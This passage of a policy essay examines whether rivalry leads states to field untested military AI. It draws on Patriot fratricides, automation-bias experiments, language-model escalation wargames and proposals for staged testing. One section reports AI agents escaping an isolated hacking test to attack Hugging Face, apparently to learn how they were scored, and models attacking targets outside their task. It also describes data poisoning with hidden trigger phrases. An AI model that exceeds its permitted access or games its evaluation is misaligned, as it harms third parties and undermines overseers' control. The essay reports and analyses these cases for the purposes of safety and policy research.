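Rivalry may also shorten testing indirectly, through these pressures. An official who wants a larger budget can tell Congress that China is ahead, and Congress may then attach a deadline to the money. A programme manager who cuts a test to meet that deadline will be thinking about funds, as the V-22's manager was, even though a foreign rival helped to create the deadline. Researchers who ask managers for their reasons would miss this effect, but they would exaggerate it if they counted every budget deadline as part of a race, because the V-22 had such a deadline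 without any competitor.

Auditors could separate the causes better by repeating GAO's V-22 count across many AI projects, recording how many test conditions engineers planned, managers kept and crews completed. If rivalry is shortening tests, the completed share should fall most for systems that China is also close to fielding. Staff cuts and budgets are the likelier cause if the share falls as much for payroll software. Three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, complained in a letter of 21 September 2026 that agencies were putting AI adoption ahead of governance, according to Military Times. The test counts would give the senators firmer evidence than staffing figures, though much of the data would probably have to stay classified.

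## What unready systems do to security

The harm from an unready system does not depend on why someone fielded it early. If a missile battery mistakes an ally's aircraft for an enemy missile and shoots it down, the aircrew die whether the battery program's managers were trying to beat China or meet a budget deadline. Cases that are weak evidence of racing can therefore still show how unready systems fail and how large D, the damage from a failure, may be.

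### Attacks on the wrong target

The best-documented case is the Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. An operator must approve each shot in its semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot's computer classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

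Several things had already gone wrong. The software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land met them. The Tornado should have identified itself by answering a coded radio signal, but its transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could have checked a second, simpler code, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and no wider picture of the airspace.

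The army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, but spent little time on false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A person made the final decision and followed the procedure, but this did not prevent the mistake.

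Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire without a second check. Hawley (2017), an army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the 1970s, describes in *Patriot Wars* what happened less than two weeks later. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. Its missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

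The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. Hawley puts more weight on the officer's misunderstanding of the automatic mode, though both accounts can be true. The standby rule was a sensible response to the first accident, but commanders introduced it in the middle of a war, and it created a new way to fire by mistake. Forces may also need to test the fixes they make while using a system.

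The Patriot was also very good at its main job. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight certain successes and one probable one. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and Patriots mistakenly engaged friendly aircraft twice, an error rate of about 0.005 per cent of sorties. But Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in all, so 18 per cent of them were against friendly aircraft.

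A peacetime trial with 1,000 friendly flights would have had about a 95 per cent chance of finding no such error. When friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy aircraft, a system can identify almost every friendly one correctly and still aim many of its shots at friendly aircraft.

The Patriot is an awkward example of an immature system because it had been in service since 1984 and followed fixed rules instead of learning from data. Some of its weaknesses were well known. The Defense Science Board wrote that the identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Hawley's early studies supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and he warned about it again in 1992. More testing would not have saved the aircrews unless someone had acted on the results.

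The case also weakens the argument that forces learn best by using a system, because experience made the army trust this one more than the evidence justified. The army first used automatic mode in combat in the 1991 Gulf War. According to Hawley, there were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the army remembered the successes and became complacent.

Evidence from recent wars is poorer. Israel's Gospel system has recommended a very large number of targets in Gaza, but outsiders don't know exactly what data it uses. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, points out that if commanders cannot trace which data produced a recommendation, they cannot reliably explain why a strike took place. Critics and the army may therefore both be unable to establish whether the software caused a particular mistaken strike.

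On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) gave no cause because an investigation was under way. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that unnamed sources suspected the pilot of at least one Kuwaiti fighter. Neither account links the incident to AI, and it may have been ordinary human error.

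### Trusting a machine too much

Automation bias helps explain why a person who checks a machine's output may add little protection. In experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, people monitored instruments either alone or with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events it failed to report and followed its advice even when their training and other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

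The problem can grow as software improves. In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, Horowitz said that nobody relies much on an algorithm that is no better than a coin toss. One that is right nine times out of ten is much harder to challenge. The invented figures in the table show how a better program can produce a worse result.

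| Software and reviewers | Software errors | Share that reviewers catch | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, alert reviewers | 10% | 60% | 4% |
| New version, equally alert reviewers | 5% | 60% | 2% |
| New version, complacent reviewers | 5% | 10% | 4.5% |

A test of the software alone would show only that the new version had halved the errors.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied who is most prone to automation bias. In their online experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, some with advice from a human analyst or an algorithm. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most.

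The participants were members of the public answering a survey, not trained officers in a crisis. Training might reduce the bias, while fatigue and fear might increase it. Still, the result is relevant to a policy of giving commercial models to three million Pentagon staff at once. Many of them will move from knowing almost nothing about AI to knowing a little, the stage at which the bias was strongest in this experiment.

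### When speed outruns political control

A system that works as its owner intended can also cause harm if it reacts to other systems faster than people can follow. The usual comparison is with the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which American market regulators investigated in detail.

That afternoon an investment company began selling about $4.1 billion of contracts tied to American share prices. Its program sold in proportion to the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders' programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the company's program sold faster.

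At its lowest point the Dow Jones share index was down nearly 1,000 points on the day, about 9 per cent. A safeguard at the exchange then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied, and shares soon recovered most of their loss. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

No single program had malfunctioned, so testing each one separately might not have revealed the danger. Rival armies might have the same problem if their drones or cyberdefences responded to each other automatically. Scharre has called this a "flash war". If each response took two seconds, the two sides could make 300 moves in the ten minutes a minister might need to join a call. Neither army could test this properly beforehand, because it would need its enemy's software.

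War also has no exchange that can pause everyone at once, and nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards. But the comparison exaggerates the danger too, because trading programs had permission to buy and sell by themselves, whereas commanders can limit where a drone goes and what it may attack. Horowitz worries less about drones that carry out a human commander's mission at high speed than about algorithms that decide which targets to attack across a whole campaign.

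He also cites the political scientist Dan Reiter, who argues that leaders work hard to keep control of a conflict and leave themselves ways out. No known war has started through a chain of automatic reactions, so the flash crash shows that such a chain is possible but doesn't show that it is likely between armies.

### Language models in simulated crises

Officials might also ask a language model for advice in a crisis. Researchers have tried to find out what models would recommend by having them play the leaders of rival countries.

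In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues tested five language models. In each simulation, eight copies of one model led fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The simulations began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model chose a nuclear attack.

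In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play opposing leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever chose to give in or withdraw. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline, so testers who left out the deadline would have thought it safe.

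Neither study shows that the models are more warlike than people in the same game, because neither had human players. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared 214 national security experts with language models that simulated the experts' teams, using a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but they differed in particular choices, and the models could be more aggressive.

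The main objection is that simulations do not represent actual policy. A model may treat the exercise as fiction and choose whatever makes a dramatic story. The researchers also decide which actions are available and how the crisis develops. Above all, no government is known to let a language model decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain, France and China have said that people should keep control of that decision.

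The studies are more useful as a warning about the advice models give. A staff officer who asks a model for options may get a list that leaves out concessions, and never notice. Some models are also more aggressive than others, so if the Pentagon replaces its models soon after each new release, officials could start getting more aggressive advice without meaning to. Thirty days would be enough to repeat the simulations with a new model, including simulations with deadlines, if testers had prepared them in advance.

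### Models that exceed their instructions

Agents, models that take a series of actions on their own, can do harm by going beyond their assigned task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated for a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It thought their main aim was to learn how the test was scored.

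The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The earliest test was in April.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, studied similar behaviour in a simulation. Before GPT-6 Astra was released, the institute's testers switched off its cyber safeguards and found that it completed an attack nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier and less capable OpenAI model, did so in 6.3 per cent, The Next Web reported in September.

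These were tests of hacking ability, with safeguards missing or reduced, so the rates do not apply to an office assistant or a targeting program. Strict limits on what a model can access would prevent much of the harm, but the laboratories had intended to set such limits. They know their own models better than any army does, yet OpenAI took about a week after the attack to conclude that its own agents were probably responsible.

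The number of trials needed is not the main obstacle to Hegseth's aim of deploying new models within 30 days of release. If a model oversteps in 29.2 per cent of runs, 20 runs will almost certainly reveal the problem. If it oversteps in 6.3 per cent, 20 runs would miss the problem about 27 per cent of the time, but 100 runs would almost certainly reveal it, and a computer can complete that many well within a month.

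The harder part is building a realistic copy of the military network, with tempting targets the model has no permission to touch. Testers can reuse that copy for each new model, but they have to build it before the 30 days begin. They would also have to repeat the test whenever the Pentagon gave a model new tools or access, because a model that can only answer questions may behave very differently once it can send commands.

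### Openings for an enemy

An enemy looking for a system's weak points can start by deceiving its sensors. In an experiment published in 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign. An image-recognition program in a moving car then misread the sign in about 85 per cent of video frames, though any driver could still have read it. To design the stickers, Eykholt's team needed to know how the program worked. An enemy could learn similar things about a drone's software by capturing the drone or downloading the model it uses.

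Commercial models make it easier for rivals to find weaknesses in military systems. If the Pentagon adopts a model 30 days after its public release, a rival that buys access on the first day has had the same 30 days to look for weaknesses. The military version will have different settings and data, so not every attack that works on the public version will work on it.

An enemy can also poison the data a model learns from. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 harmful documents were enough to plant a hidden fault in language models of several sizes. The models worked normally until a prompt contained a particular phrase, and then produced nonsense. The number of documents needed was about the same for the largest model as for the smallest, although the largest was trained on far more text.

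The planted fault was harmless, and the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, making it far smaller than the models armed forces would want most. The same method may not produce more dangerous behaviour. But ordinary testing is poor protection against such a fault, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger phrase could run a million trials without setting off the fault. Checking where the training data came from may help more than running more trials.

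Attackers can also get in through suppliers. In 2020, investigators discovered that Russian spies had hidden malicious code in updates to network software from the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the updates, including several US government departments. Rapid updating can spread an attack like this before anyone notices, though it also lets a supplier repair known weaknesses quickly. A short delay for careful checks would reduce the risk of spreading malicious code, but a long delay would leave systems exposed to known weaknesses.

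Soldiers may also expose themselves by adopting tools that nobody has vetted. Kreps cites Ukrainian troops who used WhatsApp and Telegram to coordinate operations because the apps were convenient. Even with encryption, an enemy could learn from the pattern of messages or from captured phones. In September 2024 the Ukrainian government banned Telegram on official devices. Public AI services could cause the same problem if soldiers type plans into them. This is partly an argument for fielding approved systems sooner, since soldiers with a good official tool have less reason to use an unofficial one.

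### How failure can slow adoption

Fielding a system early can set back adoption if accidents make soldiers reject the technology. Horowitz (2026) calls this "adoption backsliding" in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Early accidents create opposition inside the bureaucracy, often to a whole technology rather than just the system that failed.

Distrust can last after the technology has improved. Breech-loading and repeating rifles were already reliable by the start of the American Civil War, but leading Union generals preferred the familiar muzzle-loaders. Horowitz cites research suggesting that the delay in adopting the newer rifles probably hurt the Union army. In a more recent survey, soldiers who needed air support preferred a crewed aircraft to a drone even when their capabilities were identical.

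Suppose that skipping tests saves six months and, using the earlier failure rates, raises the chance of a serious failure from 5 to 30 per cent. If a failure makes the force refuse to use the system for two years, the extra risk adds an average delay of six months (0.25 × 24), which cancels the time saved. If the refusal lasts only six months, skipping tests still saves four and a half months on average.

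Armies do not always abandon a system after an accident. The Patriot remained in service, and the Defense Science Board wanted to give its operators more control, with changes to the software, displays and training. These improvements came after three deaths, though warnings in exercises might have led to them earlier.

Allies may react more strongly. An American battery killed the Tornado's British crew. Kreps describes another source of friction in NATO, whose members already apply different confidence thresholds to AI output. In her hypothetical, one team fires as soon as the software recommends it, while an allied team with the same data waits for a person to review the recommendation. They could miss an opportunity and waste fuel or, in a faster battle, put friendly forces in avoidable danger. A member that fields a system early can therefore make the alliance work less well, even if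 the system is accurate.

### Technological maturity and the nuclear balance

Horowitz thinks AI may make nuclear crises more dangerous at one stage of its development and less dangerous at another. In the first of his three stages, people expect more of a technology than it can do, and automation bias is the main risk. In the second, which he calls the trust gap, the technology has improved but disappointed users trust it too little. In the third, calibration, their expectations roughly match its performance.

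Horowitz expects the greatest risk when AI improves at a moderate pace and people are enthusiastic enough to deploy an algorithm that still has serious faults. Very fast progress would make accidents rarer and soon give operators good reason to trust AI. If progress is very slow, armed forces will see that AI isn't ready and won't use it.

AI could make early warning of a nuclear attack more dangerous or safer. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. A successor who trusted an AI system too much might not question a false alarm. The system would have learned from simulated attacks, since there are almost no real ones. But a good system could detect a launch sooner and give leaders more time to think. In the trust-gap stage, the danger would be ignoring a system that had correctly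 identified a false alarm.

Horowitz's other main factor is second-strike capability, a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state that is sure it can retaliate has little reason to hand decisions to an unreliable machine. One that fears losing its leaders or missiles in a sudden attack may prepare to launch on the first warning, or authorize junior commanders in advance to launch. Horowitz worries most about states such as North Korea, and possibly Pakistan. He adds that authoritarian leaders may want machines because they do not trust their own officers.

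A first-mover advantage in AI could push rivals to field immature systems of their own, an effect that advocates of early fielding rarely consider. In the podcast, Horowitz conceded that Russia and China have long feared an American first strike. If American AI made conventional attacks much faster and more accurate, both might rush risky automation into their nuclear forces. Some of the damage from those systems would then fall on the United States, even if every American system worked.

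A state may also overestimate its own ability to carry out such an attack. Suppose an AI system must find 20 mobile missile launchers, and finds each one independently with a probability of 95 per cent. The chance of finding all 20 is only 36 per cent. If officials believe the probability for each launcher is 99 per cent, they will put the chance of finding all 20 at 82 per cent. A short test could easily miss the difference between 95 and 99 per cent, and that error might make an obviously reckless attack tempting.

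Horowitz himself doubts that such attacks will become practical soon. Launchers can move while missiles are in flight, and submarines are hard to find at sea. He also admits there is too little evidence to test his theory, because states have barely begun to use modern AI in their nuclear forces.

Horowitz's relative optimism depends partly on an assumption about testing. In the Texas National Security Review interview, he said that armed forces test and validate their systems, and that systems which do not work "won't get fielded". He added that the Pentagon usually moves too slowly. The Patriot case is a reason to doubt the assumption about testing, because the army knew about weaknesses and used the system anyway. Nuclear forces may be more careful, given the consequences of a mistake. But Horowitz's argument is weaker if political leaders waive tests or cut the staff who carry them out.

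### Whether people would do better

Horowitz proposes that it is fairer to judge an imperfect machine by asking "What was doing the job before, and how good was it?" than by comparing it with a perfect human being, as critics sometimes do. Tired, angry or badly trained people make fatal mistakes in war, so a system with a known error rate of 5 per cent may save lives if the people it replaces are wrong 10 per cent of the time.

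In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Investigators concluded that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed. The crew misread ambiguous signals under stress. Kreps uses the case to argue for better training in difficult conditions, but it could equally support automating more of the job. Nearly the reverse happened in the Patriot cases, where operators trusted a faulty classification.

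A useful experiment would give the same cases to people alone, to the software alone, and to people using the software. The Pentagon's published figures for Maven compared the first two, but analysts normally use the software, so their performance with it matters most. The people should be as tired and hurried as they would be in war. Most of the cases should involve friendly forces or civilians, as they did for the Patriot in 2003, and some should include jamming, broken communications and deception. Testers should record how serious each mistake is, because hitting a hospital is worse than wasting a missile on an empty field.

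Faster software may lead an army to attack more targets, which can increase the total harm even if a smaller share of those targets are wrong. If analysts approve 50 targets a day and 10 per cent are wrong, they make five mistakes. If software helps them approve 300 a day and only 4 per cent are wrong, they make 12. The software might still shorten the war, so the comparison should cover a whole campaign where possible.

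People also tend to make different mistakes from one another, while every copy of a model may fail in the same way on the same day. Suppose 100 air defence posts each have a 1 per cent chance of misidentifying a friendly aircraft on a given day. If their mistakes are independent, the posts will make one a day on average, and the chance of ten or more in a day is tiny. If all 100 use the same software and a single fault causes every mistake, the average is the same, but the posts will usually make no mistakes, and on one day in a hundred they will all make one together. An enemy who found the fault could choose when that happens.

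## Whether a state can test properly without falling behind

A long test programme includes many weeks in which nobody learns anything about the system, because engineers are waiting for a test site, lawyers are arguing over who owns the data, or one office is repeating another's work. For example, according to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), if the US Air Force certifies software that predicts faults in aircraft engines and the Navy wants to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy's testers don't have to read the Air Force's evidence and will evaluate the software from scratch. Courtney, a Navy lieutenant giving his own views, wants the services to agree on how much evidence is enough. A state can save this kind of time whatever its rivals do.

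### Faster tests

Building a realistic test setting may take longer than running the trials. A permanent test range, with targets, jammers, instruments and a copy of the military network kept ready, lets many programmes use the same setting instead of each building its own. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 asked for plans for such a range, if Congress provides the money.

Retesting after an update can also be quick. Suppose testers keep 10,000 test cases with known answers. A computer can run the new version through all of them overnight and list the answers that differ from the old version's. If 2 per cent differ, people need to examine only 200 cases. The cases lose their value once developers train models to pass them, so testers have to keep them secret and add new ones, including some based on tricks the enemy has recently tried.

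Test data can't be kept secret from a supplier that runs the test. According to Courtney, a 2024 manual from the Pentagon's test office requires test data to be independent of the supplier's training data. But the department still relies on suppliers' benchmarks, and War on the Rocks reports that the department has no independent way to measure whether Maven's accuracy has improved since 2024. A government-owned benchmark would also let officials compare all eight suppliers on the same cases.

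Testers can start before a model goes on sale. Klare reports that an executive order Trump issued on 2 June 2026 provides for developers to voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government review before release. If military testers took part, they would have some results before Hegseth's 30 days began.

Courtney worries most that the Pentagon handles performance and security separately, so a system can pass one set of tests without facing the other. He wants every programme to include deliberate attacks from the first stage of testing.

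### A staged release

Courtney proposes three levels of scrutiny. Chatbots and other office tools would go through automated checks in 72 hours. If one service had already certified a logistics or intelligence aid, the others would review it in 15 days. Targeting systems and autonomous weapons would need a full assurance case, a structured argument, supported by test results, that a system is trustworthy enough to field in particular conditions.

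The same software can have uses at all three levels, so an army can release it in stages. The table gives an invented example, a model that finds vehicles in drone video.

| Stage | Earliest start | What the model does | Evidence required first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 3 | Searches old video | It passes automated security scans and a standard benchmark |
| 2 | Day 18 | Analyses live video, but analysts do not see its answers | Reviewers find no serious difference between the test data and the army's own video |
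| 3 | Month 3 | Shows its answers to analysts, who check each one | It labels 300 friendly or civilian vehicles without calling any of them hostile |
| 4 | Month 12 | Proposes targets to commanders | It does the same with 3,000 such vehicles, some in snow or under jamming; analysts catch most of the errors that testers plant; engineers fix the weaknesses that an independent team finds |

If the model never makes this mistake in the 300 trials before stage 3, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it makes the mistake less than about 1 per cent of the time. The 3,000 trials before stage 4 lower that limit to 0.1 per cent, again if there are no failures. If one failure occurs, the testers need about 4,700 trials in all, without a second failure, to support the 0.1 per cent limit. Stage 2 can supply many of the trials, because the model works on real video while its mistakes cannot hurt anyone.

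Suppose searching old video is worth 2 a month to the army, helping analysts is worth 4 and proposing targets is worth 4. If the army held back every use for a year, it would lose 120. With the staged release it loses about 60, because it waits three days for the first use, three months for the second and a year for the third. The army is in effect comparing the risks of delay and failure separately for each use. D, the damage from a failure, is small when the model searches old video and large when it proposes targets.

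An army that releases models in stages will run several versions at once, using the newest to analyze archived video and an older, better-tested one for targeting. Commanders will be tempted to skip a stage when a model has done well so far. Officials can make that harder by specifying the evidence required for release before trials begin, and by leaving the decision to someone whose budget does not depend on the release.

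### Monitoring after release

A model can get worse in service even if nobody changes it, because the enemy repaints its vehicles or the season changes. Engineers call this drift. Courtney recommends monitoring for it automatically, with joint reviews every quarter and a new assurance case every year. He notes that the monthly reports in Hegseth's strategy track new capabilities rather than fielded ones that have drifted.

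Monitoring need not take many people. Suppose a model's error rate rises from 5 to 10 per cent. An analyst who checks 100 of its answers a week, and raises the alarm at ten or more errors, has a 96 per cent chance of noticing the rise within four weeks. While the error rate is still 5 per cent, the analyst will raise a false alarm in about 3 per cent of weeks. The checking takes less than half of the analyst's time if each answer takes ten minutes.

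Monitoring a system in use can make up for weak tests beforehand only if the checkers can learn the right answers. They can find out whether a logistics program ordered the correct parts, but they may never learn what was inside a building that a missile destroyed.

### Whether testing slows adoption

Advocates of early fielding can object that even fast tests take time. A 15-day review takes half of the 30 days Hegseth allows for a new model. Congress has ordered a common framework for assessing models, but Courtney expects it by June 2027, which is too late for Hegseth's leading projects.

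The usual argument that testing need not put a state behind is that soldiers adopt tested systems sooner. War on the Rocks argues that operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then bypass it. Suppose half of all units use an untested model from the first day, while nine in ten use a tested one that arrives two months later. Total use of the tested model catches up after four and a half months and is higher from then on. But if a better model replaces both after three months, the army gets more use from the untested one. The argument is therefore strongest when most of the test evidence carries over from one version to the next.

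It is also more of a plausible claim than a finding. Ukrainian soldiers stopped using the Altius drone because it crashed, which supports the claim, but the experiments on automation bias show that people often trust a machine without good evidence. So an untested model, with its faults, may spread through an army as quickly as a tested one.

A state can also reduce the disadvantage of waiting for tests by preparing for an emergency release. It builds the system, trains the users and continues the tests, but lets commanders field it at once if war begins. In the first section's example with q at 0.10, the gain from fielding now was 7. If an emergency release would secure 80 per cent of that benefit, the extra gain from fielding now falls to 1.4, well below the loss from skipping the tests. This would not help against a surprise attack that succeeds within hours, and a weapon in storage may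 deter a rival less than one in service.

### Riding out a rival's lead

Frelinger and Mueller want to make it less dangerous to come second. Their AGI Rideout strategy would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces as those forces change. They want the United States to avoid disaster however AI develops and to keep its options open, and they say the strategy is not meant to win the race or to slow it.

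In the earlier formula, resilience lowers L, which can make testing first the better choice. But in the race models, a country in the lead that insists on staying there has less room for caution the more its rival is tempted to overtake it, and American resilience does little to reduce China's temptation. Resilience therefore relieves the pressure only if a country's leaders are willing to be second for a while, which is hard for a government that has promised dominance.

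Resilience may also appeal to people who want to win. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects AI accidents to become normal and argues that a country that copes with them better could gain a growing competitive advantage. He bases this on scenarios, not measured results.

The strategy would fail if a breakthrough let a rival destroy a country's nuclear forces before they could retaliate. James Fearon, like Weisiger, thinks such a breakthrough is unlikely (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania). He adds that a defender can use decoys and move weapons unpredictably. He also argues that the attacker cannot rehearse the whole strike in the real world, so it would be staking its survival on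 an immature system.

### Declarations and summits

A state acting alone cannot make its rivals test their systems. In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it promise to test military AI rigorously throughout its life, guard against unintended behaviour, and be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. The declaration has no legal force and provides for no inspections, so it works mainly through meetings at which officials compare their practices. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not, so most of the endorsing states are not racing against each other.

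A parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has lost support from the major powers. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, backed a short call to action in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

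United Nations talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could eventually produce binding rules on autonomous weapons. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

On 21 November 2026, countries at UN talks agreed to spend two years working on an instrument, but left its legal status open. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate". The UN's disarmament chief called the agreement a significant achievement, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

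The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Such a ban would nearly outlaw immature ones, because a state can't show that a weapon is predictable without testing it. But it would not cover software that recommends targets to people, which is how American forces used AI in Iran.

### Washington and Beijing

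TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that people must remain in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is useful even without inspections because each side has its own reasons to keep it. But a president making the final decision could still rely on a faulty AI warning of an attack.

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start talks on AI. In September they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with Trump's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. They also announced a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other, according to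 InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

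The dialogue may also cover testing. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. He was talking about new models in general, not weapons. Learning a rival's test methods also doesn't tell a government whether the rival uses them.

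Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's news agency reported only a general remark by Xi about keeping AI under human control, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). On 28 November, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

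The word "major" matters because it could exclude individual strikes. If a president orders an air campaign and software then chooses each target, a person has still been involved in launching it. But Bessent said in the same interview that the two leaders wanted people involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover individual strikes. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

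### An agreement on incidents

Horowitz has proposed an "autonomous incidents agreement", according to *AI and Geopolitics*, the Belfer Center's summary of a talk he gave at Harvard. The agreement would set rules for how autonomous systems behave in peacetime and standard procedures for calming a dangerous encounter. He thought it was realistic because the great powers share an interest in avoiding accidental conflict.

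His models are Cold War agreements on ships and aircraft. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed each other and sometimes collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required crews to keep clear of each other, banned mock attacks and provided a set of signals. Officers from the two navies also met every year to review recent incidents. The agreement did not limit how many ships either side could build.

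A version for autonomous systems might require drone boats to stay a fixed distance from crewed ships and to transmit a signal showing that nobody is on board. It could also require a government to answer within an hour when another asks whether a drone's approach was deliberate. Each side could check most of this without seeing the other's software. The agreement would also give a navy another reason to test its boats, because it could not safely promise that untested boats would keep their distance.

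A government could still blame a deliberate provocation on a software fault, and peacetime rules do not stop a state from fielding an unready weapon on land. Political quarrels can also interrupt the meetings. In August 2022 China cancelled maritime safety talks with the US military after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

### Why nobody can count good tests

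Inspectors cannot verify good testing by counting, as they can with missiles. Two states may each report 3,000 successful trials, one having tested against decoys and jamming and the other on an open field in good weather. To prove that its tests were harder, the first state would have to show its rival the test cases. If its system had failed some of them, the rival would learn how to beat it, and if it had passed them all, the rival would learn how capable it was.

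In the collection from RAND and Perry World House, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI are closely connected and often do the same things, so inspectors would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets together. Nuclear technology is easier to monitor because it has few uses and needs facilities that outsiders can observe.

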